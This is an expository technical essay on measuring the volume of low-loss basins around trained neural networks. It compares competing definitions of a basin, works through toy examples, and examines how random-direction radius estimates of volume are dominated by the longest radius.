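# Estimating the Volume of Neural Network Basins in High Dimensions, and Where Volume Reasoning Breaks Down

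## Why the volume around a trained network is measured

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights and biases, that training sets. The list of all n of these numbers is the network's parameter vector, which can be treated as a point in an n-dimensional parameter space. For toy networks n is a few thousand, and for large language models it runs to billions. Around the point where training ends there is usually a region of other points whose networks perform about as well, and researchers try to measure the n-dimensional volume of that region. Most do so because volume might explain why neural networks work on data they weren't trained on. Settings that work on new data may take up far more of the parameter space than settings that don't, and training may end in them for that reason.

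### Loss, training and curvature

Training needs a number to push down, and that number is the loss. For a network that sorts inputs into classes, Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, use the standard form

L(θ) = −(1/m) Σ log p_θ(x, y)

Here θ is the parameter vector, the sum runs over the m training examples, and p_θ(x, y) is the probability that the network assigns to the correct class y of example x. A network that assigns probability 0.9 to the correct class on every example has a loss of about 0.105, and one that assigns equal probability to each of ten classes has a loss of about 2.3.

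The loss is like a height above each point in parameter space. Gradient descent starts from random weights and repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the version in common use, computes the direction from a small random batch of examples at each step, which takes less compute but adds noise. A minimum is a point from which no small step lowers the loss. In practice, researchers also use the word loosely for wherever training ended with a low loss.

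At a minimum the slope of the loss is zero, and the Hessian, the n × n matrix of the loss's second derivatives, describes how quickly the loss rises nearby. Its eigenvectors are the principal directions of the landscape at that point, and its eigenvalues are the curvatures along them. A step of length t along a direction with curvature λ raises the loss by about ½λt², so the loss rises by ε at a distance of about √(2ε/λ). A direction with half the curvature is therefore about 1.4 times as wide. If λ is zero, the direction is flat and the formula puts no limit on its width. A minimum is called flat if its curvature is mostly low and sharp if its curvature is high.

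### The generalization puzzle

The training error is the share of training examples that a network gets wrong. Its users care about the true risk, the probability that it misclassifies a fresh example from the same source. They cannot compute the true risk directly, so they estimate it with the test error, the share of mistakes on examples kept out of training. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, define the generalization gap as the difference between true risk and training error. Classical statistical learning theory guarantees a small gap when the class of candidate models is not too flexible.

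Neural networks are too flexible for that guarantee to apply. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained an image network with about 1.65 million parameters on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, after replacing the training labels with random ones. The network still fitted all of the training labels, but its test accuracy was about 10%, which is chance. Trained on the true labels without weight decay or data augmentation (two common devices against overfitting), the same network again fitted all of them and scored about 86% on the test images. A perfect fit to the training data is therefore not, by itself, evidence that a network will perform well on new data.

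Useless settings also exist for the true labels. Zhang and colleagues prove that a simple two-layer network with 2m + d parameters can produce any labelling of m examples with d input values each. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 input values, so 123,072 parameters are enough to label all 50,000 training images correctly and all 10,000 test images incorrectly. Wu, Zhu and E (2017), in *Towards Understanding Generalization of Deep Learning*, reached such settings in practice by adding deliberately mislabelled "attack" examples to the training set, but hardly ever saw one without those examples.

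Many parameter settings fit the training data, and few of the ways they could label new data are accurate, yet ordinary training from a random start usually finds a setting that does well. "Few" here refers to a count of behaviours. Of the 10^10,000 ways to label 10,000 test images with ten classes, only a vanishingly small share gets even half the images right. This count doesn't settle whether the good settings also take up little volume in parameter space, since a great many settings may produce the same behaviour. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) states more neutrally that some of the countless settings that fit the training data generalize and others do not.

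Wilson (2025) argues in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that neural networks are not uniquely mysterious, because any very flexible model can generalize if it has a soft preference among the solutions that fit the data. His example is a high-order polynomial with a penalty that grows with the order of each term. It fits a straight line to linear data and bends only when the data require it. This seems right, but not all flexible models have a suitable preference. Huang and colleagues trained a linear model and a neural network of similar size on CIFAR-10, both with several times more parameters than training images. Both fitted the training set perfectly, but the linear model classified 49% of the test images correctly, while the network classified 92%. A plain neural network has no penalty in its loss like the one Wilson's polynomial uses, so the source of its preference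 still needs explaining.

### The volume hypothesis

The usual explanation for why training finds networks that generalize is that SGD has an implicit bias toward particular solutions among those that fit the training data. Zhang and colleagues prove that, for linear models, SGD always ends at a solution with small weights. The volume hypothesis is instead that training finds well-generalizing solutions mainly because they fill more of parameter space, so almost any method of reaching a low loss would probably find one.

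The volume argument claims that good regions are bigger and that training lands in regions roughly in proportion to their size. The second claim could be wrong even if the first is right, because gradient descent follows a path downhill from its starting point and does not draw points at random. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) distinguish a strong version of the claim about training from weaker ones. In the strong version, the probability that training ends at a given parameter setting depends only on the starting distribution and the loss there, as if training were exact Bayesian inference. They think this is likely false for real networks. They find a weaker version more realistic, in which the probability of landing in a whole low-loss region is proportional to its size, but the optimizer can favour some spots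 within it.

What gives the geometric claim its force is the number of dimensions. Make a square 1% wider in each direction and its area grows by about 2%; a cube gains about 3%. In n dimensions the factor is 1.01^n, which is already about 21,000 when n is one thousand. For a network with one million parameters it is

1.01^1,000,000 ≈ 10^4,321

or 4,321 orders of magnitude, an order of magnitude being a factor of ten. A 1% difference in width would be invisible on any plot of the loss. Yet if one threw points at parameter space at random, the wider region would catch 10^4,321 of them for every one that fell in the narrower. Huang and colleagues make this the centre of their argument: the chance that a random search hits a region scales with its volume and not with its width. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, use a factor of two in every parameter, which multiplies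 the volume by 2^n. With a million parameters that is about 301,000 orders of magnitude.

Numbers this large exceed the limit of ordinary computer arithmetic, which is about 10^308. Very small volumes are rounded to zero, such as that of a ball of radius 1 in a million dimensions, which is roughly 10^−2,383,766. Researchers therefore work throughout with the log-volume, the logarithm of the volume. Logarithms turn the product of many widths into a sum, so the example becomes 1,000,000 × log₁₀ 1.01 ≈ 4,321.

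This calculation depends on the region being wider in every direction. Suppose one region is 1% wider than another in half of the million directions and 1% narrower in the other half. The gains and losses nearly cancel, and the first region's volume is about 22 orders of magnitude smaller. Volume depends on the average of the logarithms of the widths, and measuring a handful of directions is not enough to determine that average. Small errors also compound. An estimator that overestimates every width by 1% overestimates the volume by 4,321 orders of magnitude, so a measured difference between two networks is meaningful only if it is larger than the measurement error.

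### Where the idea came from

The link between large regions and good generalization predates modern deep learning. In the mid-1990s, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima* described an algorithm that looks for a large connected region of weights with similarly small error. To make the search practical, they measured a box inside the region. Each weight has a tolerance, which is how far it can move up or down, while all the others move too, before the error becomes unacceptable. Multiplying the tolerances gives the volume of the box. The algorithm minimizes the training error together with the sum of the negative logarithms of the tolerances, which amounts to the negative logarithm of the box's volume.

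They expected this to help because of description length. A weight with a wide tolerance can be written with few digits, so a network in a large box takes fewer bits to specify and should therefore be less prone to overfitting. The journal article *Flat Minima* (1997), which later work usually cites, sets out the same algorithm with a Bayesian version of the argument.

A theorem that Wilson relies on gives this reasoning a more exact form. Choose, before seeing any data, a probability P(h) for each possible function h. Then with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of m training examples, and with errors counted between 0 and 1,

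true risk of h ≤ training error of h + √[(ln 1/P(h) + ln 1/δ) / 2m]

P(h) can be the share of random starting weights whose network computes h, which gives functions with larger volumes tighter guarantees. With 50,000 training examples and no training errors, the bound drops below 100% only if P(h) is larger than about 10^−43,429, so even an extremely small share can be enough. But the theorem holds for every choice of P, and it cannot show that the functions with large volumes are ones that suit real photographs. Sterkenburg and colleagues raise a related objection to the wider family of explanations based on simple solutions. Classical theory connects generalization with the simplicity of a whole class of models, they argue, and they know of no theorem that does the same for individual models.

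Hochreiter and Schmidhuber wanted an algorithm that would seek out large regions. Wu and colleagues argued in 2017 that ordinary training ends up in them without being designed to. They started from the observation that random starts almost always lead to good solutions. If the starts are uniformly distributed, the probability of reaching a good solution equals the share of volume from which training leads to one, so the bad solutions must have almost none. This inference is sound only because they defined a basin as all the starting points that lead to a given minimum, and it comes close to restating the observation in terms of volume. Huang and colleagues, whose paper appeared in 2019 and again at a workshop in 2020, made the argument testable by instead measuring the region around a minimum in which the loss stays below a cutoff.

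Chiang, Ni and colleagues introduced the name in 2022 in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, where they trained networks with methods that use no gradients. The simplest is guess and check, which draws random weights until one draw classifies every training example correctly. The probability that it lands in a given region of solutions is exactly proportional to that region's share of the distribution it draws from, so it shows the effect of volume without the influence of an optimizer.

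Even if the volume hypothesis is true, it does not explain why solutions differ so much in volume. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) raises this objection to the proposal of Wu and colleagues, which it otherwise welcomes. Its answer is that the map from parameters to functions is heavily biased, so that simple functions take up far more of parameter space than complicated ones. Pakman and colleagues also attribute large good regions to this simplicity bias. They add that whether a network generalizes well depends on the new data as well as on the network and its training set.

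### How researchers measure it

Researchers have measured this volume in three main ways. Huang and colleagues measured how far they could move from the trained network in random directions before the loss crossed the cutoff, then combined these radii into a volume. Wu and colleagues estimated the region's widths from the eigenvalues of the Hessian, which measure the curvature of the loss. A cruder related method counts the directions that are flat or nearly flat. Pakman and colleagues used Monte Carlo sampling to estimate how much of parameter space has a given training and test accuracy. The sampling follows a long random walk through the space, with rules that push the walk out of places it has already visited often.

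## Which region counts as the basin

"Basin" has several meanings in this literature, and the regions it refers to can differ enormously in size. Huang and colleagues used it for the points in a neighbourhood of the minimum whose loss is below a cutoff. Scherlis and Belrose call this definition ambiguous because it doesn't specify the neighbourhood. Researchers who study the energy of molecules use the word for all the points from which steepest descent leads to a given minimum. Ballard, Das and colleagues (2017), in *Perspective*, apply that meaning to neural networks.

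### Four definitions

For a loss threshold ε, the sublevel set contains all parameter vectors whose loss is below ε. This set may consist of several separate pieces, and the piece containing a trained network is that network's connected component. A point belongs to this component if a continuous path, straight or curved, connects it to the trained network and the loss stays below ε along the whole path.

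The star domain contains every point that can be reached from the trained network, the anchor, along a straight line on which the loss stays below ε. Scherlis and Belrose define their neighbourhoods this way, and show that the random-direction method of Huang and colleagues estimates the volume of the star domain rather than the whole component.

A basin of attraction does not depend on a threshold. It contains all the starting points from which a stated procedure ends at a given minimum or set of minima. Theoretical work mostly uses gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps:

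dθ/dt = −∇L(θ)

Here ∇L is the gradient, the vector of the loss's slopes. Real gradient descent takes steps of finite size η, moving from θ to θ − η∇L(θ), and its basins depend on η.

Under SGD, where training ends depends on the order of the data as well as the starting point. Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab (2025), in *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, repeated an experiment in which copies of a network share the first k passes through the training data and then train on it in different orders. When the copies separated early, the loss was high on the straight line between their final weights. This barrier shrank rapidly as k increased. Training from a given starting point therefore has a probability of ending in each region, and the basins have sharp edges only if the order of the data is also fixed.

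The KL neighbourhood replaces the loss with a measure of how differently two networks behave. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of a probability distribution q from another, p, is

D(p‖q) = Σ p log(p/q)

where the sum runs over the possible outputs. It is zero only if the two distributions are the same. For each input, Scherlis and Belrose take p from the anchor and q from the other network, and they average the divergence over a set of inputs. The KL neighbourhood is the star domain in which this average stays below a threshold, usually 0.01 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms). In a two-class problem, a network that gives a class probability 0.86 where the anchor gives it 0.9 is about 0.007 nats away. One that gives it 0.85 is about 0.011 nats away and falls outside.

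### Which region contains which

The star domain always lies inside the connected component, since a straight line is one kind of path. Gradient flow never raises the loss, so a flow that starts in the component stays there. If the component is bounded and the minimum is its only point with zero gradient, every such flow ends at the minimum, so the basin of attraction contains the whole component. This can fail if the component also holds a second minimum or a saddle, or if it is unbounded and the flow can diverge instead of reaching the minimum. With finite steps, it can also fail because a step jumps out of the component. The component rarely contains the whole basin of attraction, because the basin usually includes starting points with a high loss.

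A loss with one parameter is enough to show most of this. The function

L(x) = (x² − 1)²

has minima at x = 1 and x = −1, with a hump of height 1 between them. The loss is below ε where x² is between 1 − √ε and 1 + √ε. At a threshold of 0.01, the region around x = 1 runs from about 0.949 to 1.049 and is 0.100 wide. At a threshold of 1 the regions around the two minima meet at x = 0, and at any higher threshold they form a single interval. Ballard and colleagues call a group of minima that merge in this way a superbasin.

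The basin of attraction of x = 1 under gradient flow is the set of all positive numbers, whatever the threshold. This half-line is infinitely long, and at a threshold of 0.01 it contains the entire sublevel region around x = 1. At a threshold of 1.21, the merged interval runs from −1.449 to 1.449. Half of its points flow to −1, and the basin extends past 1.449, so neither region contains the other.

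Gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 gives yet another basin. At x = 2 the slope is 24, so the first step has length 2.4 and lands at −0.4, and the descent ends at −1. From any starting point further than √6 ≈ 2.45 from zero, the steps grow and the descent never converges. The basin of x = 1 consists of the interval from 0 to about 1.87 and infinitely many shorter intervals on both sides of zero. All these intervals together have a length of only about 2.45.

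Liang and Montúfar (2025), in *Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes*, prove similar results for models that must express a number as the product of two others, or as the inner product of two vectors. Apart from a set of zero volume, the starting points from which gradient descent converges form a bounded region that depends on the step size. Near the region's edge, arbitrarily close starting points can lead to minima with very different weights. Adding a penalty on large weights makes the edge a fractal. The shape of a basin of attraction therefore can't always be inferred from the landscape near the minimum.

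### Solutions joined by low-loss paths

The double well has two isolated minima, and small networks can have many. Ballard and colleagues found 19,045 minima for a network with six hidden units and 52 weights and biases, trained on at least 500 examples. Minima need not be isolated in an overparameterized network, which has more parameters than there are constraints from the training data. *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks* (2018) considers a smooth network with n parameters and d training examples. Each example supplies one equation, which removes one dimension, so the parameter vectors with zero loss, if any exist, generically form a smooth surface, or manifold, of n − d dimensions. "Generically" means that an arbitrarily small change to the data may be necessary. With a million parameters and 50,000 examples, the manifold has 950,000 dimensions.

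This theorem doesn't establish whether the manifold is connected. The evidence that much of it is connected comes from mode connectivity, the finding that low-loss paths join separately trained networks. *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape* (2018) reports such paths between random pairs of trained image networks (ResNets and DenseNets) on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The search starts with a chain of points on the straight line between two networks. It treats the points as if springs joined them, moves each one at right angles to the chain to lower its loss, and adds points where the loss is still too high. Training loss along the finished paths stayed essentially the same as at the ends, while test error rose slightly. The paper conjectures that the whole region with loss below a certain low threshold is one connected component.

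The paths can be simple. *Exploring Neural Network Landscapes* (2024) finds that two straight segments meeting at a third solution are enough to join typical minima of sufficiently overparameterized networks. It calls this star-shaped connectivity, which is different from the star domain around a single anchor. Requiring one straight line between two solutions is stronger. Researchers usually reorder one network's neurons to match the other's before testing for such a line, as *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) notes.

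A path between two networks shows that they are in the same component, but it doesn't show that every solution is. Nguyen (2021), in *A Note on Connectivity of Sublevel Sets in Deep Learning*, proves that every sublevel set is connected if the first layer has at least N + 1 units, where N is the number of training examples, and the later layers and activation function meet further conditions. For CIFAR-10 that would be 50,001 units, far more than usual. With only N units, the result can fail in a two-layer network. Swapping two hidden units of a perfect solution gives another perfect solution, but for some data no path of perfect solutions connects the two. *Explaining Landscape Connectivity of Low-cost Solutions for Multilayer Nets* (2019) also constructs an overparameterized two-layer network whose optima are not all connected by low-loss paths. Mode connectivity is thus well supported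 for the solutions that training finds, but it doesn't always hold for all solutions.

It is still enough to undermine the connected component as a definition. If the component around one trained network also contains many others, its volume does not belong to any of them in particular. The loss

L(u, v) = ½(uv − 1)²

shows the problem with two parameters. It is zero wherever uv = 1, so one can slide along a curve from (1, 1) to (10, 0.1) without any loss at all. The straight line between these points passes through (5.5, 0.55), where the loss is about 2.05. At a threshold of 0.01 the two solutions are in the same component, but (10, 0.1) is outside the star domain of (1, 1). The solution (2, 0.5) is inside it, because the loss on the way there never exceeds 0.008. The star domain does keep distant solutions apart, but it does so because the manifold bends away from the straight lines, and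 no barrier along the curve marks the boundary.

The basin's volume also depends on the exact position of the anchor. He, Huang and Yuan found in *Asymmetric Valleys* (2019) that the loss around trained networks often rises steeply on one side and slowly on the other. In one direction from a trained ResNet, the slopes on the two sides differed by a factor of 15. A point further from the steep side can look like a flatter minimum even though it lies in the same valley.

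Training also doesn't necessarily explore all of a connected region. Di Carlo and colleagues built low-loss paths between image networks and found that the curvature rose toward the middle while the loss stayed almost level. They then trained networks from points on a path with SGD, returning the weights to the path after every 15 steps. The networks drifted back to the ends, even where this meant a slightly higher loss, and did so faster with smaller batches or larger step sizes. Noise in SGD keeps pushing the weights up the sides of the valley, and where the sides are steeper, the average effect is a push toward flatter regions. Di Carlo and colleagues conclude that the valley is effectively divided into regions that SGD is extremely unlikely to leave. But networks that weren't returned to the path moved away from it in other directions, so the experiment doesn't establish how long ordinary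 SGD would stay in one region.

### A single solution attracts almost nothing

Basins of attraction separate the solutions on a connected manifold, because each starting point flows to only one of them, but each solution's basin has zero volume. For example, gradient flow on L = ½(uv − 1)² keeps u² − v² constant, and the only starting points that flow to (1, 1) are those with u = v > 0. These points form a half-line, which has zero area, so a random start in the plane has probability zero of landing on it.

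The same happens in higher dimensions. If the manifold of minima has m of the n dimensions, the points that flow to any one minimum form a surface with only n − m dimensions. In the example with a million parameters, each solution attracts a 50,000-dimensional surface, whose volume in a million-dimensional space is zero. Boumal, Criscitiello and Rebjock (2026), in *Smooth, globally Polyak–Łojasiewicz functions are nonlinear least-squares*, prove this for smooth losses that satisfy

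‖∇L(θ)‖² ≥ 2μ(L(θ) − L*)

everywhere, where L* is the lowest possible loss and μ is a positive constant. The condition guarantees a slope wherever the loss is above its minimum, so it rules out saddles and poor local minima.

Real networks generally don't satisfy this condition everywhere. Even ½(uv − 1)² violates it at the saddle (0, 0), where the slope is zero but the loss is ½. But near a well-behaved manifold of minima, the result holds under much weaker assumptions. *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?* (2021) assumes only that the loss curves upward in every direction that leaves the manifold, and that gradient flow from nearby points ends on it. The map from starting points to end points is then smooth. *Solution manifold and Its Statistical Applications* (2020) adds that the flow meets the manifold at right angles.

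For an overparameterized network, it makes sense to ask about the basin of attraction of a set of solutions, such as all those with test accuracy above 95%. This is because the basin of a single parameter vector has zero volume, however well that network generalizes.

### Loss or behaviour

If neither low loss nor gradient flow can give a single solution its own volume, a third option is to define the basin by how far the parameters can move before the network computes a noticeably different function. The loss is a poor measure of that difference because, as *Don't Stop Me Yet* (2026) notes, even solutions with zero loss may make different predictions on new inputs.

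A toy model with one parameter x, which outputs x^z for an input z, illustrates the difference. If the only training example has input 2 and target 1, the squared error is the double well (x² − 1)². The solutions x = 1 and x = −1 fit this example equally well, but for an input of 3, the first outputs 1 and the second outputs −1.

A change in behaviour can also lower the loss. Suppose the anchor gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 on every input of a two-class problem, and another network gives it 0.99. The loss falls from 0.105 to 0.010, so the second network is inside any sublevel set that contains the anchor. But its KL divergence from the anchor is 0.144 nats, far above the threshold of 0.01.

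The two criteria coincide when the anchor gives the correct class a probability of 1. The KL divergence then reduces to −log q, where q is the probability that the other network gives to that class, and this is the other network's loss on the example. For an anchor that fits its training data with near-certainty, the KL neighbourhood measured on the training inputs is therefore almost the same as the star domain for the loss. The criteria differ when the anchor is less certain or when the comparison includes new inputs.

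The choice of inputs is therefore part of the definition. The toy model's two solutions, for example, behave identically if the only input is 2. In their main experiments, Scherlis and Belrose used held-out inputs, such as 1,024 images from CIFAR-10. They prefer KL because it needs no correct labels and is always zero at the anchor, even if training stopped before reaching a minimum. They also expect KL neighbourhoods to be more compact than regions of low loss, and so easier to measure.

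The web post *Hessian and Basin volume* initially defines the basin as the points that flow downhill to the minimum and have a loss below a threshold. In the double well, this definition separates the two sides at any threshold. It cannot separate regions of a connected manifold, and a comment under the post proposes a "basin segment" instead. Its volume would be the width across the manifold, measured from the curvature of the loss, multiplied by the extent along the manifold, measured by how far one can move before the behaviour on validation data changes. This is a sensible compromise, but it still depends on arbitrary thresholds for the loss and the change in behaviour.

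### Attraction in theory, local geometry in practice

Some of the early evidence for the volume hypothesis relies on two definitions of a basin. Wu and colleagues reasoned about basins of attraction under gradient flow but considered their volume too hard to estimate directly. They argued that a large basin usually goes with a flat valley around the minimum, so they measured the curvature there. For a network with 3,781 parameters, they used the largest eigenvalues of the Hessian, and for one with about half a million, they estimated the Hessian's overall magnitude. Solutions that generalized badly had much higher curvature.

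That is evidence about the landscape near the solutions, and it bears on attraction only if the assumed link between the two holds. The link can fail even in one dimension. The function sin²(2x) has a minimum at x = 0 with a curvature of 8, the same as the double well at x = 1. Around each minimum, the region below a threshold of 0.01 is 0.100 wide. But the basin of attraction is about 1.57 wide for the sine function's minimum and infinitely wide for the double well's. Real networks may be more regular, but Wu and colleagues did not test whether they are. They called their curvature measure "only a rough estimate" and said a better, non-local quantity was needed.

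Yu and Morozov (2026), in *Neural network optimization strategies and the topography of the loss landscape*, also use the language of attraction, but they measure the loss along paths between solutions. They trained four small networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, using SGD and a version of L-BFGS, a method that estimates the curvature to choose its steps. From 75 random starts with each method, they kept the 48 solutions with the lowest training loss. They then searched for low-loss paths between 300 random pairs of solutions and recorded the highest loss on each path. In three of the networks, this highest loss was lower between SGD solutions than between L-BFGS solutions. The exception was an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input, where L-BFGS showed little of the overfitting seen in the other three.

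Yu and Morozov conclude that SGD explores smooth basins of attraction and that L-BFGS finds deeper, more isolated minima. Their results show that the choice of optimizer affects which solutions training reaches. But they measured the heights of paths, not volumes, and did not map which starting points lead to which minima. Each height is only an upper limit, because a better search might find a lower path. L-BFGS also used all the training data at every step, while SGD used batches of 64 images, so the comparison can't separate the effect of curvature information from that of noise.

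### What each region is good for

The chance that training reaches a solution is, by definition, the volume of that solution's basin of attraction, provided that only the starting point is random and the volume is weighted by how likely each start is. But testing whether one point belongs to the basin takes a complete training run. Physicists have estimated such volumes for packings of spheres, but for networks Scherlis and Belrose mention only a possible method, measuring the region around a starting point from which training produces the same final behaviour. Low-loss regions are an exact guide to the chance of being reached only for methods like guess and check, where the relevant volume is that of the whole sublevel set.

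Low-loss regions are better suited to measuring tolerance to perturbation, meaning how far the weights can move before the network stops working. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber were concerned with this tolerance. The star domain is a conservative measure of it because it leaves out low-loss points that lie behind a ridge of high loss.

The volume of the KL neighbourhood measures how much of parameter space computes nearly the same function as the anchor, at least on the chosen inputs. Scherlis and Belrose acknowledge that loss neighbourhoods relate more directly to some forms of the volume hypothesis, but they expect KL to be a good proxy because the Hessians of KL and the loss are closely related.

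## Measuring the radius along random directions

In a star domain, the straight line from the anchor to any point stays inside the domain, so one distance per direction, called the radius, fully describes the domain's shape. Huang and colleagues estimate the volume from radii measured along random directions, and later studies use their method with some refinements.

### From radii to a volume

Let u be a direction, written as a vector of length 1 in the n-dimensional parameter space, and let r(u) be the distance from the anchor to the edge of the star domain in that direction. A small patch of directions, of size dΩ, cuts a thin cone out of the domain. At distance t from the anchor the cone's cross-section has size t^(n−1) dΩ, so the volume of the cone is

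∫₀^r(u) t^(n−1) dt dΩ = (1/n) r(u)^n dΩ

Adding up the cones over all directions gives the total volume V:

V = (1/n) ∫ r(u)^n dΩ = ω_n · E[r(u)^n]

E stands for the average over all directions, each equally likely. The constant ω_n = π^(n/2) / Γ(1 + n/2) is the volume of an n-dimensional ball of radius 1. It equals 2 in one dimension, π in two and 4π/3 in three. Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions.

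In one dimension there are only two directions. From the minimum of the double well at x = 1, with a threshold of 0.01, the edges are 0.051 away on the left and 0.049 away on the right. Doubling their average of 0.050 gives the width of 0.100 found earlier, and this works even when the anchor isn't exactly in the middle.

An ellipse is a better test because its radius varies. If it extends 2 from its centre along one axis and 1 along the other, its area is π · 2 · 1 ≈ 6.283. At an angle φ from the long axis, the radius satisfies

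r² = 1 / (cos²φ / 4 + sin²φ)

This gives an r² of 4 along the long axis, 1.6 at 45 degrees and 1 along the short axis. Four directions spaced 45 degrees apart have an average r² of (4 + 1.6 + 1 + 1.6) / 4 = 2.05, which gives an area of 6.44. With eight directions spaced 22.5 degrees apart, the average is 2.0006 and the area is 6.285. The radii have to be squared before they are averaged, because averaging the eight radii first and then squaring gives an area of only 5.92.

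The formula gives only the volume of the star domain, because it measures each line only up to the point where it first leaves the region. Fan and colleagues work out an exact example for a network whose output depends only on the product of two weights. With the loss ½(uv − 1)² from the previous section and a threshold of 0.01, their formula gives an area of about 0.41 for the star domain around (1, 1). The connected component around the same point is an endless strip along the curve uv = 1, with infinite area.

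### The procedure

To estimate the volume around a trained network:

1. Draw one number from a standard normal distribution for each of the n parameters, and divide the resulting vector by its length. This gives a direction u. A Gaussian vector is equally likely to point anywhere, whereas a point drawn uniformly from a cube would favour the corners.
2. Move the weights along u to some trial distance and compute the loss. If it is still below the threshold, double the distance until it isn't.
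3. Find the crossing by bisection. Compute the loss halfway between the longest distance known to be inside and the shortest known to be outside, keep the half that contains the crossing, and repeat. Twenty halvings shrink the interval by a factor of about a million.
4. Repeat this for k directions to get the radii r₁ to r_k.
5. Average the values of r^n and multiply by ω_n, working in logarithms throughout.

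The standard way to do the last step is the log-sum-exp formula, which factors out the largest term before adding. With M = n log r_max, where r_max is the largest of the k radii,

log V ≈ log ω_n − log k + M + log Σ exp(n log r_i − M)

The largest term in the sum is now exactly 1. Any term that the computer rounds to zero was too small to matter.

The radii have to be very accurate because small errors compound. In a million dimensions, an error of one part in a million is harmless, but one part in a thousand is not. The search can also fail when the threshold is very low. When Scherlis and Belrose lowered their KL threshold to 10⁻⁶ nats, the differences became too small for the computer's floating-point arithmetic. The search no longer converged, and the estimated volume for one of their networks dropped abruptly.

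Bisection also assumes that the loss crosses the threshold only once. EleutherAI, the research group behind Scherlis and Belrose's paper, defines the radius in its description of the algorithm as the distance to the first crossing, but bisection can find a later one. Suppose the search in the double well starts at x = 1 and tries a distance of 2 to the left. It lands on the other minimum, where the loss is zero, so it continues outward and returns a radius of 2.05 instead of 0.05.

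Such mistakes are probably rare for random directions in real networks. Xu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Visualizing, Rethinking, and Mining the Loss Landscape of Deep Neural Networks*, found that the loss along Gaussian directions almost always forms a single simple valley. They found more complicated curves by searching for special directions.

### Settings and cost

Huang and colleagues counted a point as inside the basin if its loss was below 0.1. They measured the radius along 3,000 random directions. Their results came from ten training runs on the "swiss roll", a toy problem with two classes of points arranged in spirals, and four on SVHN, a collection of photographs of house numbers.

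Fan and colleagues used the same threshold for most tasks, but 0.01 for arithmetic modulo 97, where typical losses are much smaller. They took 500 directions per network and rescaled each one to the size of the network's weights, which changes the coordinates in which the volume is measured. Estimating one volume took 50,000 forward passes over the dataset, or about 100 per direction. The method needs no gradients, since a forward pass only computes the network's outputs. But for MNIST, which has 60,000 training images, 50,000 passes means evaluating three billion images. They left out the full-dataset measurements for their convolutional networks because of the computation required.

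Bisection would need far fewer passes for the same precision, since seven halvings locate a radius more finely than 100 evenly spaced points. Fan and colleagues don't mention bisection. They describe moving along each direction by a coefficient between 0 and 1 at a chosen resolution, which suggests evenly spaced steps. A grid is less likely to skip the first crossing, but if the 100 points are evenly spaced, a radius halfway along the line is known only to within about 2%. For their main MNIST network, which has about 235,000 parameters, a 2% error in the radius changes the volume by roughly 2,000 orders of magnitude. Fan and colleagues measured identical volumes for some networks trained from different random seeds, which they attribute to insufficient resolution.

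Scherlis and Belrose mostly used 100 directions and measured behaviour on small held-out sets of 773 images for a handwritten-digit classifier and 20 text sequences for a language model with 31 million parameters. An estimate therefore takes little enough compute to repeat throughout training.

### What unbiasedness guarantees

An estimator is unbiased if its average over many repetitions equals the true value. This one is unbiased because each direction is drawn uniformly at random, so the expected value of ω_n r(u)^n for a single direction is V. Averaging over k directions reduces the scatter without changing the expected value.

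A typical estimate can still be too low. In the ellipse, a single random direction gives an area below the true one about 61% of the time, and half of all directions give 5.03 or less. Directions near the long axis give overestimates large enough to bring the average up to the true area. In high dimensions this imbalance becomes extreme, and almost every estimate from a feasible number of directions is too low.

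Large overestimates, by contrast, are very unlikely. The estimate is never negative and its average equals the true volume, so the chance that it is too high by a factor of c or more is at most 1/c. Scherlis and Belrose point out that the chance of overestimating by 100 orders of magnitude or more is therefore at most 10⁻¹⁰⁰. This bound covers the randomness of the directions, but not errors in measuring the radii.

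Researchers report log V. The logarithm of an unbiased estimate of V is too low on average, because the average of the logarithms is at most the logarithm of the average.

The argument also assumes that the volume is finite. In an infinitely long strip of width 2 with the anchor on its centre line, a random direction almost always hits a side at a finite distance, so every sample looks normal. But the average of r² over all directions is infinite, so the estimate does not converge to a finite value. *Hessian and Basin volume* makes this criticism and notes that the median estimate rises without limit as the number of directions grows. EleutherAI avoids the problem by replacing r^n with a Gaussian-weighted integral, which stays finite even if the radius is infinite.

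### The largest radius decides the result

Small differences in radius become huge differences in volume, so only the longest radii contribute noticeably to the average. Even in a thousand dimensions, a radius of 0.99 contributes only about 0.004% as much as a radius of 1.

The size of the remaining error is easy to bound. The sum of the k values of r^n is at least r_max^n and at most k times that. The logarithm of the estimate therefore differs from

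log V ≈ log ω_n + n log r_max

by at most log k. For 3,000 directions this is about 3.5 orders of magnitude, which is negligible next to volumes that differ by thousands. Fan and colleagues also leave out ω_n when they compare networks with the same number of parameters, since it is then the same for all of them.

The effect appears even in small networks. Scherlis and Belrose measured 3,000 directions around a network with 4,810 parameters, and the combined estimate was almost the same as the largest single sample. For an image network with 3.4 million parameters, one outlier among 1,000 directions determined the result.

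In practice, then, the method is a search for the longest radius. Adding directions can raise the maximum but can't lower it, so estimates tend to grow as directions are added, and two volumes are comparable only if they were measured with the same number of directions. When Fan and colleagues repeated their measurements with 50 directions instead of 500, all the volumes were smaller, but the trends between networks stayed the same.

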